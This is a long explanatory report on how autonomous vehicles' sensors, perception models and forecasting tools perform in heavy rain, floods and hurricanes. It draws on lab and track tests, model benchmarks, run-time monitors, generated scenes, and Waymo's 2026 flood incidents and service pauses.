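| 97° (mildly water-repellent) | 15 mm/h | 14% |
| 5° (water spreads into a film) | 100 mm/h | 44% |
| 38° (water spreads less) | 250 mm/h | 12% |

The mildly repellent cover did worse in light rain than the 5° cover did in rain almost seven times as heavy. Small beads of water stuck to it and bent the laser beams much more than a thin, flat film does. Extremely repellent covers stayed mostly dry because the drops bounced or rolled off. The water-repellent coatings that drivers put on windscreens may therefore be a poor choice for lidar covers. The percentages apply to one type of lidar and a nearby wall, so they can't be converted directly into a loss of range on the road.

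### Tests on tracks

Outdoor tracks allow longer distances, but they need a lot of water. *REHEARSE-3D* (2025) reports recordings from two kinds of lidar, an ordinary camera and a thermal camera under sprinklers at the CARISSMA track in Germany. The rain covered up to 112 metres of track at 10 millimetres an hour, 56 metres at 25 millimetres an hour, and only 28 metres at 50, which is little more than half the stopping distance at 40 mph.

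Recordings like these show how the data degrade, but not whether a car would crash. AAA, the American motoring organisation, tested that directly in *Effect of Environmental Factors on ADAS Sensor Performance* (2021). It used four 2020 family cars with automatic emergency braking and lane keeping, driver aids that are much simpler than a robotaxi's system. A pump in the boot sprayed 1 litre of water a minute over the windscreen, in front of the camera, while the wipers ran at a middle setting. The road stayed dry and the spray did not reach the radar.

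In the braking test, each car drove toward a soft dummy car stopped in its lane, and the driver did not intervene. The cars hit it in 17% of the wet runs at 25 mph and 33% at 35 mph. In the lane-keeping test, the cars drove at 45 mph while the driver held the wheel loosely. They crossed a lane marking in 69% of the wet runs. The Volkswagen Tiguan left its lane in all four of its wet runs and the Toyota RAV4 in two, although it had also done so once in the dry runs.

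AAA planned only four runs per car at each speed, and it excluded the Tiguan from the braking results because it braked by radar alone. If all the runs took place, the 33% is 4 collisions in 12, which is consistent with a true rate between about 10% and 65%. The test still shows that water on a windscreen can cause these systems to fail on a dry road with good grip.

More recent work suggests that AAA's spray was realistic for heavy rain. Over a windscreen of about 1.3 square metres, a litre a minute is about 46 millimetres an hour. Pao and colleagues used 34 millimetres an hour to reproduce moderate rain at 75 km/h (47 mph), and 98 millimetres an hour for heavy rain. They controlled the size and speed of the drops far better than AAA did, but they measured lost laser points rather than collisions, so their results can't show whether newer cars would brake more reliably.

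### Measuring the depth of floodwater

A laser beam from a car roof 2 metres high meets water 50 metres ahead at an angle of only about 2 degrees. At that angle, calm water reflects nearly 80% of the light away from the car. Malone, Demmel and Glaser (2026), in *FRED*, drove a Renault Zoe fitted with cameras and lidar up to floodwater at five places around Brisbane, Australia. The lidar often received no reliable returns from most of the water. A gap in the data can be a sign of water, but dark, wet asphalt may also return very little light.

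Cameras have trouble detecting standing water because it looks like whatever it reflects. The image software that Malone and colleagues tried missed much of the flooding at distances where a car would still have had time to stop. It also misidentified shadows and uneven road surfaces as water, which could make a car brake unnecessarily.

Detecting the water doesn't reveal how deep it is. Muddy water looks much the same whether it is 2 inches deep or 2 feet, and a car's radar waves barely penetrate the surface. Several methods get around part of this problem:

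- **Polarisation:** Light reflected from water at a low angle vibrates mostly in one direction. *3D tracking of water hazards with polarized stereo cameras* (2017) used a pair of cameras with polarising filters to pick out this light and locate the water. Some earlier methods compared the water's colour with the sky and worked best in open country, at distances over 7 metres. All of these methods find the surface, not the bottom.
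- **Familiar objects:** *Automated Floodwater Depth Estimation Using Large Multimodal Model for Rapid Flood Mapping* (2024) had an AI model estimate depth from photographs by comparing the waterline with road signs and vehicles. One answer put the water at about 2 metres beside a sign, and another put it at about 1.3 metres beside a truck. The estimates varied when the model lacked clear criteria. That may be good enough for mapping a disaster, but a car has to distinguish a few inches from a foot.
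- **Maps:** If a car knows the height of the road, it can use the water's edge as a level. Suppose that the edge lies where the road is 10.0 metres above sea level and the lowest point ahead is at 9.6 metres. Still water there would be 40 centimetres deep. Fast-flowing water may not be level, and a flood can wash the road away under the surface.
- **Road gauges:** Radar is much more useful when it points straight down. A gauge above an underpass can measure the distance to the water and subtract it from the known distance to the dry road. It covers only one place, and it needs power and a working connection to warn the car.

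The map method looks the most practical for a fleet that already has detailed maps, but it requires the car's exact position. The Zoe's satellite positioning, with corrections from an outside service, was accurate to about 5 centimetres. Matching camera images to stored ones is a possible backup. At one badly flooded site, Malone and colleagues found that this matching identified the right place in 61% to 90% of images, depending on the software, compared with 100% when the road was dry.

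### Cleaning and combining sensors

Wipers, washers and air jets can remove water from a sensor, but not rain from the air in front of it. Cleaning should still help considerably, since much of the lidar's loss seems to come from water on its cover. The clearest wind-tunnel evidence is on designs with no moving parts. Pao and colleagues found that tilting the cover helped water-repellent materials a little because the wind pushed drops off. A small flap that sped up the air across the cover helped more, though it made little difference to extremely repellent covers, which already shed water well. In AAA's test, some cars failed to brake in time even with their wipers running throughout.

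A car can also use degraded sensor data as a warning of bad weather. In controlled tests, *Weather Influence and Classification with Automotive Lidar Sensors* (2019) distinguished rain and fog using lidar data alone, with a score of 97%. Estimating the rain rate is harder, but a car needs to know it if its operational design domain has a limit in millimetres per hour. According to *Probabilistic Rainfall Estimation from Automotive Lidar* (2021), an earlier lidar method had a relative error of 55%, so a reading of 10 millimetres per hour could mean 5 or 15. The 2021 paper reported a significant improvement using ordinary car lidar.

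Sensor fusion combines different kinds of sensor so that one can make up for another's weakness. In *4D mmWave Radar for Sensing Enhancement in Adverse Environments*, Peng, Tang and colleagues (2025) review research on radars that measure height as well as distance, direction and speed, and describe them as robust in rain, snow and fog that seriously degrade cameras and lidar. Radar is therefore a sensible backup for detecting a stopped car, which is a large metal object, but it is much less help with lane lines or the depth of a flood.

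The benefit of fusion also depends on the sensors failing at different times. If a camera misses one obstacle in 10 and a radar misses one in 20, and the misses are unrelated, both will miss the same obstacle only one time in 200. But a burst of rain can cover the lens and fill the radar signal with clutter at the same time, so the true figure could be much worse. Simulated data can hide this problem. *FogDrive* leaves its radar data undegraded, which is reasonable for fog, but a system tested the same way in simulated rain would appear safer than it is.

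### Artificial rain and hurricane rain

Rain machines often produce a different amount of rain than they are set to. Xia and colleagues report that a setting of 50 millimetres an hour at CARISSMA produced an average of 31. At PAVIN, a French test chamber, a setting of 175 produced 139. The rain is also uneven. Rasshofer and colleagues found peaks under the nozzles of their indoor system, which could produce only 27 millimetres an hour.

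These differences can change the result of a test. In one experiment that Xia and colleagues describe, a lidar lost points as the rain increased but recovered some of them at 120 millimetres an hour, the highest setting. The experimenters attributed this to a change of nozzles that altered the size and spread of the drops. In another experiment, at 20 to 40 millimetres an hour, the number of points hardly changed with the rain rate, although the reflections got weaker.

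Xia and colleagues scored artificial rain by how closely its drops matched real ones in size and speed. They measured the rain at 45 points in an area of 2.4 by 7.2 metres and compared the results with about 10,000 samples of real rain. The two paths through the rain that they judged best scored 0.43 and 0.46, where 1 is a perfect match. Both were equivalent to real rain of about 8 to 12 millimetres an hour, far below the rate assumed for a hurricane's rain band.

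Hurricane winds would put a sensor well outside these test conditions. A parked car facing a 64-knot wind meets air at 119 km/h, compared with 100 km/h in the wind tunnel. If the car drives into that wind at 40 mph, it meets air at 183 km/h. Wind at car height is usually weaker than the official measurement at 33 feet, but gusts can exceed that measurement.

Hurricane rain can also carry sand, salt and torn leaves. The closest any of these tests came to such debris was a separate trial in which AAA stamped insects and dirt onto an otherwise dry windscreen in a fixed pattern of small spots. This had little effect on lane keeping and caused no collisions. A wet leaf can cover a camera's entire view, and a wiper may drag it across the glass without removing it.

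## Tests of trained models on weather they have not seen

A self-driving car's camera may capture a flooded street clearly even in the rain, but the model that interprets the image may have learned from very few such scenes.

Researchers measure how unfamiliar weather affects a model by training it on images of one kind of weather and testing it on images of another. They can easily repeat these tests on thousands of images, but the images cover rain, fog, snow and darkness far better than floods or flying debris.

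### How a model can be wrong and confident

Training adjusts a model's internal settings, often many millions of them, until its outputs match the labels on a large set of examples. This process doesn't check the outputs for scenes unlike those examples. Under a distribution shift, the model still produces an answer, which may be right if the new scene has enough in common with the old ones.

The model's confidence comes from the same training and can fail in the same way. Many classifiers convert a raw score, z, for each category into a probability using the softmax formula:

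p(car) = e^z(car) / (e^z(car) + e^z(truck) + e^z(pedestrian))

Suppose a garden shed floats down the street, and the model gives it raw scores of 6 for car, 2 for truck and 1 for pedestrian. The formula converts these scores into a 98% probability that the shed is a car. The three probabilities have to add up to 100%, so they show only that the shed looks more like a car than like a truck or a pedestrian. An extra category for "something else" helps only if its training examples resemble the objects that appear in the storm.

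*Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) distinguishes unfamiliar scenes from those outside the operational design domain. A car may be permitted to drive on a flooded street that is unfamiliar to it, so checking its position and the rain rate can't reveal every unfamiliar scene. A familiar dry road can also be off limits because it is just outside the mapped area.

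### Trained on clear days, tested in bad weather

In *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?*, Mahin, Das and colleagues (2026) trained five object detectors on 12,424 clear daytime images from BDD100K, an American collection of driving footage. An object detector draws a box around each object and labels it. They then tested the detectors, without further training, on ACDC, a Swiss collection of real images taken in fog, rain, snow and at night. They measured performance with mAP50, a score that combines how many objects a detector finds with how many of its boxes are wrong.

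The best detector, YOLO11m, scored 68% in clear weather, 52% in rain and 32% at night. In rain, its score fell by 6% for cars, 24% for pedestrians and 52% for buses. It found 55% of the pedestrians in the clear images and 42% in the rainy ones.

Weather may not explain all of this, because the detectors also faced Swiss streets, Swiss buses and different cameras. YOLO11m scored slightly higher in Swiss fog than in clear American weather, which suggests that the two collections are not equally difficult. *Bridging Clear and Adverse Driving Conditions* (Shapiro, Showgan and Mullick, 2025), from the German engineering company Bosch, offers a better comparison because both its clear and its bad-weather images came from ACDC. The model labelled every pixel as road, car, person and so on, a task called segmentation. The score, mIoU, measures how well the labelled areas overlap the true ones.

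| Model and score | Clear | Fog | Rain | Snow | Night |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLO11m, object detection (mAP50) | 68% | 69% | 52% | 52% | 32% |
| REIN, segmentation (mIoU) | 79% | 83% | 79% | 77% | 58% |

The segmentation model's score did not drop in rain, though it fell 21 points in darkness. The model builds on a network of about 300 million parameters, pretrained on a large general collection of images that probably included many wet streets. Its result shows that ordinary rain need not be a serious problem for a trained model. The two rows measure different tasks, however, so comparing them can't show how much of YOLO11m's drop came from the rain.

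Neither test can show whether performance declines steadily or drops sharply at some point, because both group images by type of weather, not by rain rate. But detection of a single object can fail suddenly. If the software ignores boxes with less than 30% confidence, it will ignore a pedestrian whose score falls from 31% to 29%.

Lowering that threshold in bad weather recovers some of the lost objects but causes false alarms. Taylor, Picón and Dhakal (2026), in *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving*, counted these for a detector allowed to miss 20% of objects. In real photographs of fog, rain, snow and sandstorms, the right threshold for each condition produced 1.6 to 6.2 false alarms per image. At night, a threshold set on clear days missed 28% to 36% of objects, and lowering it enough to get back to 20% produced 43 to 117 false alarms per image. Tracking objects from one frame to the next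 would remove many of these, but a car could not brake for even a small share of the rest. The method also depends on knowing the current weather, and their camera-based weather estimators could not reliably identify fog.

At least some detectors' confidence scores were more reliable in bad weather than the softmax example might suggest. Mahin and colleagues compared each detector's confidence with how often its boxes were right. For YOLO11m, the average gap was about 2 percentage points in all conditions. For Faster R-CNN, an older design, it grew from 20 points in clear weather to 28 in rain. These figures leave out objects that a detector misses completely, such as a pedestrian, because only the boxes it draws have confidence scores.

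### End-to-end driving

Some newer systems use a single trained model to turn camera images into a planned path. In *Coordinating Perception and Planning for Test-Time Adaptation in End-to-End Driving*, Fang, Cui and colleagues (2026) added artificial fog and snow at the highest severity setting to recorded drives from the nuScenes collection. They measured how far each plan strayed from the path the human driver took over the next three seconds, and how often a car following the plan would have hit something.

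Fog raised the collision rate of UniAD, a well-known driving model, from 0.29% to 0.32%. Snow more than tripled the original rate, to 0.97%, although the average distance from the human path grew by only a quarter, from 0.94 to 1.18 metres. In four other models, snow multiplied the collision rate by about three to six. Collisions can rise sharply when the average error grows only modestly, because a few extra centimetres matter most when the car is already close to something.

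Fang and colleagues also tried letting the models adapt while driving. After each step, their method compares the car's planned position with its actual one. It then adjusts about 0.1% of the model's parameters to reduce both that error and the model's uncertainty, and reverses any adjustment that increases the error. This prevented about a fifth of the extra collisions in snow. The method would be risky in floods, because a car that drives into deep water exactly as planned has no position error to correct, and reducing uncertainty can make the model more confident in a wrong interpretation.

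These were open-loop tests, in which the recorded drive continues whatever the model plans, so mistakes can't build up as they would on a road. *LaWanle* (2026) compared open-loop and closed-loop results for ordinary turns. Leading models succeeded on 86% to 95% of turns on NAVSIM, a benchmark that scores a four-second plan, but failed turns when they had to keep driving in a simulated scene. Good open-loop scores in fog are therefore weak evidence that a car could complete a trip in fog.

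Tests on real vehicles avoid this problem but are slow. *Real-World Perturbation Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2026) describes a vehicle driving a full route with raindrops or mud on its windscreen, three times per condition. Even three runs without a failure would be compatible with a failure rate of up to 63%.

### Larger models, more sensors and language models

Larger models lose somewhat less of their score in weather they have not seen. In tests by Mahin and colleagues, a small version of the YOLOv8 detector lost 29% of its score in rain, and a medium version lost 25%. Faster R-CNN lost only 19%, but its initial score was so much lower that it still did worse in rain than YOLO11m.

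Vision-language models, which answer questions about images in words, are trained on a far wider range of scenes than any driving dataset contains. In *ObsDriveBench*, Yan, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested 14 of these models, and two versions they trained themselves, on about 13,000 multiple-choice questions about real driving, much of it in rain, sleet, snow and fog. The models received camera images, and lidar and radar data drawn as overhead maps.

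Most models chose the cautious action when visibility was poor. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro did so in 99.8% of cases, but it correctly judged whether a proposed path was safe only 72% of the time, and how well a given sensor could detect an object 54% of the time. Nvidia's driving model, Alpamayo-1.5, scored 99.6%, 42% and 12% on the same questions. The cautious answer appears to be correct for every question about which action to choose, so a model that always recommended caution would score just as well. In a hurricane, a car that always stops may stop somewhere dangerous, such as a causeway.

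The scores were low even in normal weather. Gemini judged the sensors correctly 56% of the time in normal weather and 52% in rain. Training had a much clearer effect. Yan and colleagues started with a model that scored 42% on these questions in normal weather and 44% in snow. Training it only on normal weather raised its score in normal weather to 65% but lowered its score in snow to 37%. After further training in bad weather, it scored 68% in normal weather and 63% in snow. A company that tunes its models on sunny streets could make them worse in storms without seeing the decline in its usual tests.

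Adding lidar and radar to the camera raised the average score for driving decisions by only 1.6 points in one model and by less than half a point in two others. Most of these models had probably been trained on few overhead radar maps, so the result is weak evidence about systems that combine raw sensor data from the start.

### Detecting unfamiliar scenes

A run-time monitor can help a car recognise scenes its model can't handle by scoring how unusual each input is. When the score passes a threshold, the car can slow down, pull over or contact a remote assistant. The simplest score is the model's lack of confidence, which fails in cases like the floating shed. Another measures how far the input lies from the training examples in the model's internal representation.

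To set the threshold, engineers can run the monitor on ordinary driving that the model did not train on. If they pick the level that only 1% of this driving exceeds, the false alarm rate is 1%. The miss rate, which is the share of unfamiliar scenes that stay below the threshold, is harder to measure because engineers can test only the unfamiliar scenes they thought to collect.

Even a good monitor raises mostly false alarms when storms are rare. Suppose it checks the scene once a minute, and one minute in 1,000 is unfamiliar. A fleet of 500 cars drives 100,000 minutes in under three and a half hours, of which 100 are unfamiliar and 99,900 are familiar. A monitor with a 5% miss rate and a 1% false alarm rate catches 95 of the unfamiliar minutes but also flags 999 familiar ones, so only 9% of its alarms are real. The operator may well raise the threshold to reduce false alarms. The table shows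 what happens if a storm then makes half of all minutes unfamiliar.

| Monitor setting | Real alarms in ordinary driving | Unfamiliar minutes missed in the storm |
|---|---|---|
| 5% missed, 1% false alarms | 95 of 1,094 (9%) | 2,500 of 50,000 |
| 30% missed, 0.1% false alarms | 70 of 170 (41%) | 15,000 of 50,000 |

The second setting is far more comfortable on a normal day but much worse in the storm. Forecasters usually predict a hurricane days ahead, so an operator could switch to the sensitive setting when a warning is issued and accept the extra stops.

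Monitors can also add up evidence over time. *Adaptive Multi-Mode Out-of-Distribution Detection for Trajectory Prediction in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) tracks how wrong the car's predictions of other road users turn out to be, and looks for the moment when the errors change character. A standard way to do this is the cumulative sum:

S(new) = max(0, S(old) + error − k)

The allowance, k, is a little above the normal error, so S stays near zero in familiar conditions. Suppose k is 0.8 metres and the errors jump to an average of 1.2 metres on a flooded street. S then grows by an average of 0.4 at each reading. With ten readings a second and an alarm threshold of 4, the alarm comes after one second. Doubling the threshold makes false alarms much rarer but delays the alarm by another second, during which a car at 40 mph travels 18 metres. *Latent Dynamics-Aware OOD Monitoring for Trajectory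 Prediction with Provable Guarantees* (2026) describes the same trade-off between false alarms and delay.

This kind of monitor cannot detect a flood on an empty street, because the errors it tracks accumulate only when there are other road users to mispredict.

### Generated storms

The other main remedy is to create the missing scenes. Shapiro and colleagues did this for ordinary bad weather. They recorded drives in a simulator and replayed the same traffic in fog, rain and darkness, which gave them matching pairs of images. Another program made some of the images more realistic and added snow. They then used the pairs to train a model to turn real clear-weather photographs into bad-weather ones. The cars and kerbs stay in place, so the original labels still apply to the new images.

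They compared this with real bad-weather images and with simple edits such as blurring and colour shifts. Their generated set also included these edits.

| Added to the clear training images | Clear | Fog | Rain | Snow | Night |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 78.6% | 83.5% | 78.7% | 77.0% | 57.8% |
| Simple edits | 78.2% | 83.3% | 79.5% | 77.8% | 60.6% |
| Generated images and simple edits | 81.7% | 83.4% | 79.0% | 77.9% | 60.5% |
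| Real bad-weather images | 78.8% | 85.5% | 82.4% | 82.5% | 62.1% |

Shapiro and colleagues report that their generated images closed 42% of the overall gap between training on clear images alone and adding real bad weather. Much of that gain came in clear weather. In rain, the images closed about 9% of the gap, slightly less than the simple edits alone, so generated rain was not a full substitute for real rain.

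In February 2026, Waymo (2026) announced the Waymo World Model, which generates whole scenes for its driving software to drive through. It is based on Genie 3, a Google DeepMind model trained on a huge and varied set of videos to produce 3D environments that respond to a user's actions. Waymo trained it further to generate what the car's cameras and lidar would record. Engineers can specify a scene by describing it in words, setting the road layout and traffic, or supplying an ordinary dashcam video. The model generates new views as the software steers, so a mistake affects what the software encounters next, unlike in an open-loop test.

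Waymo's examples of simulated scenes include a tornado, a raging fire and a flooded suburban cul-de-sac with floating furniture. No fleet could safely film enough scenes like these. Engineers can also rerun a scene with one thing changed, such as the time of day or the position of a parked car, which they can't do with a real storm.

The physics is a weakness because Genie 3 learned how floods look from videos, which rarely come with measurements of water depth or tyre grip. A generated car might drive through water that would carry a real one away. Lidar is a particular concern because real lidar often gets no reliable return from floodwater. If the generated lidar data shows a solid, flat surface there, the driving software could learn to treat deep water as road. Conventional simulators calculate forces from equations, but someone still has to choose the depth, current and grip.

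Waymo gave no comparison of generated floods with real ones, and no figures for how its software performed in them. The San Antonio flood incident came two months after the announcement. Having the generated scenes was clearly not enough to prevent it, but the incident doesn't show that the simulations were useless, since Waymo has not said how it used them.

Generated storms are better for finding faults than for proving safety. If the software drives into a generated flood at speed, engineers have a problem to investigate, even if the water looks slightly wrong, but if it stops every time, it may be relying on some detail that real floods lack. This risk is greatest when a company trains and tests on scenes from the same model, because both sets will contain the same errors. A fairer test would score the software on recordings of real floods that were not used in training.

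### Forecasting a cyclone stronger than any in the training data

Weather researchers have tested AI forecasting models on weather the models had not seen. The results matter directly to vehicle operators, who rely on forecasts to get cars and aircraft out of a storm's way. AI weather models learn from decades of past weather and can produce a forecast thousands of times faster than conventional models, which solve equations for the atmosphere.

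In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) tested whether FourCastNet, an AI weather model, could forecast a storm stronger than any it had learned from. They took global weather data from 1979 to 2015 and removed every moment when the lowest air pressure in the tropics fell below 988 hectopascals, which roughly corresponds to a Category 3 storm or stronger. This took out a quarter of the data. For comparison, they made a second version of the data that kept all the strong storms but had the same amount removed at random. They trained five models on each version and tested them on 20 Category 5 cyclones from 2018 to 2023.

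The models trained with random data removed did about as well as those trained on everything. The models trained without strong cyclones badly underestimated the intensity of such storms. For Hurricane Lee in 2023, whose winds increased by 85 mph in a day, they predicted a moderate Category 3 storm. When a forecast began with a cyclone stronger than any in the training data, they predicted that it would weaken towards the intensities in that data. Nothing in the output indicated a problem. These models forecast everyday weather, weak cyclones and the tracks of strong ones as well as the others did, so the usual scores would not have revealed the fault.

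The random removal rules out the smaller amount of data as the cause. Models that had lost only the strong Atlantic storms could still forecast them fairly well, apparently by learning from strong storms in the Pacific. Intense storms outside the tropics, which have equally low pressure but form in a different way, did not help. If driving models behave similarly, footage of flooded streets in Brisbane could be useful in Houston, while footage of puddles might not be, however much of it there was. This is only an analogy, since recognising a flood and forecasting a storm are very different tasks.

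Sun and colleagues doubt that generative AI can fill the gap, because nobody has shown that it produces physically realistic extremes beyond its own training data. They consider physics-based storms more promising. In *Gray Swan Factory*, Hakim and Agrawal (2026) altered a simulation of Hurricane Fiona, which stayed over the Atlantic as it moved north in 2022. They made small changes to the starting conditions until the weather model turned the storm west into the American coast, as Hurricane Sandy did in 2012. The artificial storm's central pressure was more than 20 hectopascals lower than Sandy's. Such storms could be used as training data, though they are only as realistic as the weather model that produced them.

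FourCastNet is an early model, and newer ones are much better. *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* (Alet, Andersson and colleagues, 2026) describes Google's WeatherNext Cyclones, which learned from about 20 terabytes of global weather data and only about 10 megabytes of data on nearly 5,000 cyclones. Its five-day forecasts of a cyclone's position were off by an average of 230 km, compared with 370 km for the leading physics-based system. It also forecast wind speed more accurately than a specialised American hurricane model. The small amount of cyclone data seems to have helped a great deal, which fits what Sun and colleagues found when they removed such data from training.

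Some AI models still forecast rare behaviour poorly. In *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026) tested another recent Google model, FGN, on cyclones from 2025. FGN located them better than the physics-based system in about 90% of cases but tended to underestimate their strongest winds. *AI Models Still Lag Behind Traditional Numerical Models in Predicting Sudden-Turning Typhoons* (2025) found that the Chinese model Pangu-Weather forecast tracks better than conventional models overall but worse when a typhoon turned suddenly.

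All of these models had strong cyclones in their training data, so their success doesn't show how they would handle one stronger than any on record. An operator deciding when to clear its cars from a coast should therefore check an AI forecast against a physics-based one, which depends much less on similar past storms.

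## What robotaxis and driverless trucks have done in storms

Robotaxis got into trouble in floods in at least three American cities in 2026, none of them caused by a hurricane. All three cases involved Waymo, which had paid services in 11 American cities by May, according to TTNews' *Waymo Halts Robotaxi Service in 5 Cities Over Flood Risk*. Most of the public evidence comes from recall documents, company statements, riders and bystanders' videos. It is good evidence that failures happened but not of how often, because few people post videos of robotaxis turning round at flooded junctions.

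### San Antonio: detecting the water and driving on

An empty Waymo car in San Antonio slowed down and drove into floodwater on 20 April. The current swept it into Salado Creek, and nobody was hurt, according to AccuWeather's *Waymo suspends robotaxi service in 6 cities after floodwater incidents* (2026).

Waymo told NHTSA in its recall report that on higher-speed roads, its car "may slow but not stop" when it detects a flooded lane that might be impassable. Waymo left the form's space for the cause blank. One possible explanation is a tradeoff between flooding and rear-end collisions. A car that stops on a 40 mph road may get hit from behind, so slowing down can seem a reasonable compromise if the water might be shallow, but even a slow car can float if the water is deep.

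Waymo's Safety Board decided on a recall four days after the incident. The interim remedy only restricted where and when the cars could drive, but Electrek (2026) described the recall as an over-the-air software update, and Engadget's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026) referred to an update that addressed the issue. Readers could easily conclude that the cars would now stop at flooded roads. In a letter of 11 May, *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), NHTSA told Waymo that its filing still lacked a description of the remedy and that it had to submit an amended report.

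The permanent fix may still be unfinished. In late November, the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo pauses service ahead of San Francisco storms* described only the added weather limits and Waymo's work on further software safeguards.

In a separate recall, Waymo also restricted driving before it had a software fix. Its cars could enter closed construction zones on freeways and continue at speed, so it restricted freeway driving while it developed software to detect the zones, according to NHTSA. The flood recall documents from May don't describe what the new software would do, so an outsider can't tell whether Waymo intends its cars to stop at the water, turn round or estimate the depth.

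### Atlanta: flooding before the first alert

The new limits did not prevent another incident a month later, on 20 May, when a downpour in Atlanta flooded streets and part of a downtown highway. An empty Waymo car drove into a flooded street and sat there for about an hour before the company recovered it, Quartz (2026) reported. One video showed a car on North Avenue with water almost up to its headlights. At least one other Waymo car had trouble, according to Click2Houston's *Waymo pauses driverless car service in Atlanta and Texas*.

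Waymo said that the roads flooded before the National Weather Service had issued any flash flood warning, watch or advisory. The company uses these alerts, among other signals, to decide where and when its cars may drive. The incident showed that the interim remedy works only if Waymo knows in advance that the risk is high. Otherwise, the car has to recognise the water and stop by itself, and the San Antonio car had failed to stop.

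The recall may also have been too narrow. It covered higher-speed roads, but the Atlanta car stopped in deep water in Midtown, according to CBS News' *Waymo expands service pause affecting Atlanta to 4 Texas cities*. If the car was on a slower street, the problem extended beyond the roads Waymo had identified.

Rachel Knudsen, a reporter for the *Atlanta Journal-Constitution*, was riding in a Waymo during the Atlanta flood when it drove through flooded roads several times before leaving her stranded. It got past one pool of water, but she said it slowed less than she expected before hitting a second, which was shallower than the worst of the flooding, according to The Washington Times (2026). A passenger can't measure speed or depth precisely, but Waymo's recordings could show when the car detected the water and how hard it braked. Her account also makes the lack of injuries less reassuring,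 because the cars that got into the worst trouble happened to be empty.

### San Francisco: stopping in the way

On the morning of 18 November, heavy rain flooded parts of San Francisco. On Oak Street, water spouted from manholes and covered two lanes. A Waymo car stopped in front of the water and blocked one of the few lanes still usable, according to *Waymo Blocks Traffic on Flooded Oak Street* (Barmann, 2026). Another car sat disabled in a flooded part of Bayshore Boulevard and also blocked traffic, CBS News reported in *Bay Area Waymo robotaxi service suspended amid storm, flooding*. A third stopped in the middle of a road and told its rider to stay inside, according to Engadget.

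The car on Oak Street stopped before the water, as the San Antonio car should have done. It had reached a minimal risk condition of sorts, which was safer for the car and anyone in it, but stopping there made the flood's effect on traffic worse for everybody behind. A human driver might have reversed, moved into the open lane or mounted the kerb.

The public evidence doesn't show whether Waymo made its cars more cautious after April and so replaced one fault with another. The streets, speeds and water depths differed, and the cars may always have behaved differently on slow streets. The disabled car on Bayshore Boulevard may also have entered the water before it stopped. One could test this by running the April and November versions of the software on the same recordings and counting how often each one stopped, drove into the water or found another route.

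### How Waymo decides to pause

Waymo paused its service at about 11 a.m. on 18 November, after cars had got stuck, and resumed it the next morning. The company said it had monitored the storm for hours and reduced the number of cars on the road, according to World Journal's *感恩節風暴逼近 Waymo暫停灣區服務*, a Chinese-language news report that drew on the *San Francisco Chronicle*.

Five days later, Waymo stopped before the next storm arrived. The table sets out its main weather pauses over the past year.

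| Start of pause | Area | What prompted it | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 December 2025 | San Francisco Bay Area | Flash flood warning | Briefly |
| Late April 2026 | San Antonio | Car swept into a creek | At least three weeks |
| 20–21 May | Atlanta | Car stuck in floodwater | No end date announced |
| 21–22 May | Austin, Dallas, Houston | Forecast of severe weather | No end date announced |
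| 18 November | San Francisco Bay Area | Heavy rain and flooded streets | Until the next morning |
| 23 November | San Francisco Bay Area | Forecast storms and very high tides | No end date announced |

Waymo paused service in San Francisco in December after an early-morning flash flood warning of what it called "critical severity," according to KTVU's *Waymo pauses San Francisco service amid severe weather*. In May, a pause in Nashville brought the total to six cities, and service had returned in some of them by the following week, AccuWeather reported. Some later articles list Austin, Dallas and Houston among the cities where Waymo's cars had trouble with floods, but Waymo said it paused there because of the forecast. Counting every paused city as a flood incident would exaggerate the number of failures.

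In mid-May, Electrek reported that service in San Antonio would probably return that week, but TTNews reported that it was still suspended on 21 May. Storms threatened the city again at about that time, so the delay doesn't necessarily mean that the recall work was late.

Waymo's reasons for the 23 November pause included forecasts of atmospheric rivers (long bands of very moist air), exceptionally high "king tides", official safety advice and a wish to keep roads clear for emergency crews. San Francisco had asked people to avoid nonessential travel, according to WSB Radio's *Waymo pausing service in San Francisco Bay Area* (2026). By the time the pause began at 4 a.m., forecasters expected a milder storm than the mayor had first warned of, with moderate rain and gusts of 30 to 40 mph, far below hurricane strength.

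A company can reasonably pause for a storm that will probably turn out to be harmless. If a pause costs C in lost service, a flood with the fleet on the road would cost L, and the probability of such a flood is p, the pause saves money on average when:

p × L > C, or p > C/L

Suppose a day's pause costs Waymo $200,000 and a bad flood would cost it $10 million in wrecked cars, claims and another recall. Based on these costs alone, Waymo should pause whenever the chance of a bad flood exceeds 2%, so up to 49 out of 50 pauses could prove unnecessary. This calculation leaves out the nurse who can't get home after a night shift and the risk to a passenger who takes a different car.

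The weather that week partly justified the decision. On 24 November, San Francisco recorded its highest November water level in more than 40 years, and cars in nearby Pacifica were partly underwater, according to The Straits Times' *‘King tide’ waves batter California coast, soaking San Francisco* (2026). But the region avoided the mass travel disruption officials had feared.

Tides are also much easier to predict than cloudbursts. Low streets by the water can flood at high tide with almost no rain, so a rainfall limit would miss them. Waymo could use tide tables and street heights to close those streets for a few hours. Closing only those streets might have kept cars running on higher ground, although it would not have dealt with the storm or the city's request that people stay home.

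### No hurricane yet in an American service area

The 2026 hurricane season could have been a much harder test for robotaxis, because several driverless fleets were working near warm water at its height. Waymo started commercial service in Dallas, Houston, San Antonio and Orlando in February, according to *Waymo Suspends Dallas, Austin, Houston Robotaxis After Flood Incidents* (Dallas Express, 2026). *Waymo driverless robotaxi service launches in Tampa* (DeVine, 2026) reported that Tampa residents could ride without a driver by early September.

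But a strong El Niño, a periodic warming of the Pacific, helped suppress Atlantic storms. The Atlantic produced one hurricane instead of the usual seven, according to NOAA's *Hurricane season wrap-up* (2026). That hurricane, Isaias, came ashore as a Category 2 storm on 9 October near Destin in the Florida Panhandle, about 300 miles from Tampa. WPTV's *Atlantic hurricane season ends with one hurricane* (2026) reported that South Florida, which includes Miami, avoided a direct hurricane strike.

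Isaias was the first hurricane to reach the American mainland since Milton in October 2024, according to WFTV's *NOAA report shows 2026 hurricane season shattered records* (2026). No hurricane has yet made landfall in an American city while driverless robotaxis were serving the public there, so we lack even the weak statistical bound that one storm without incident would provide.

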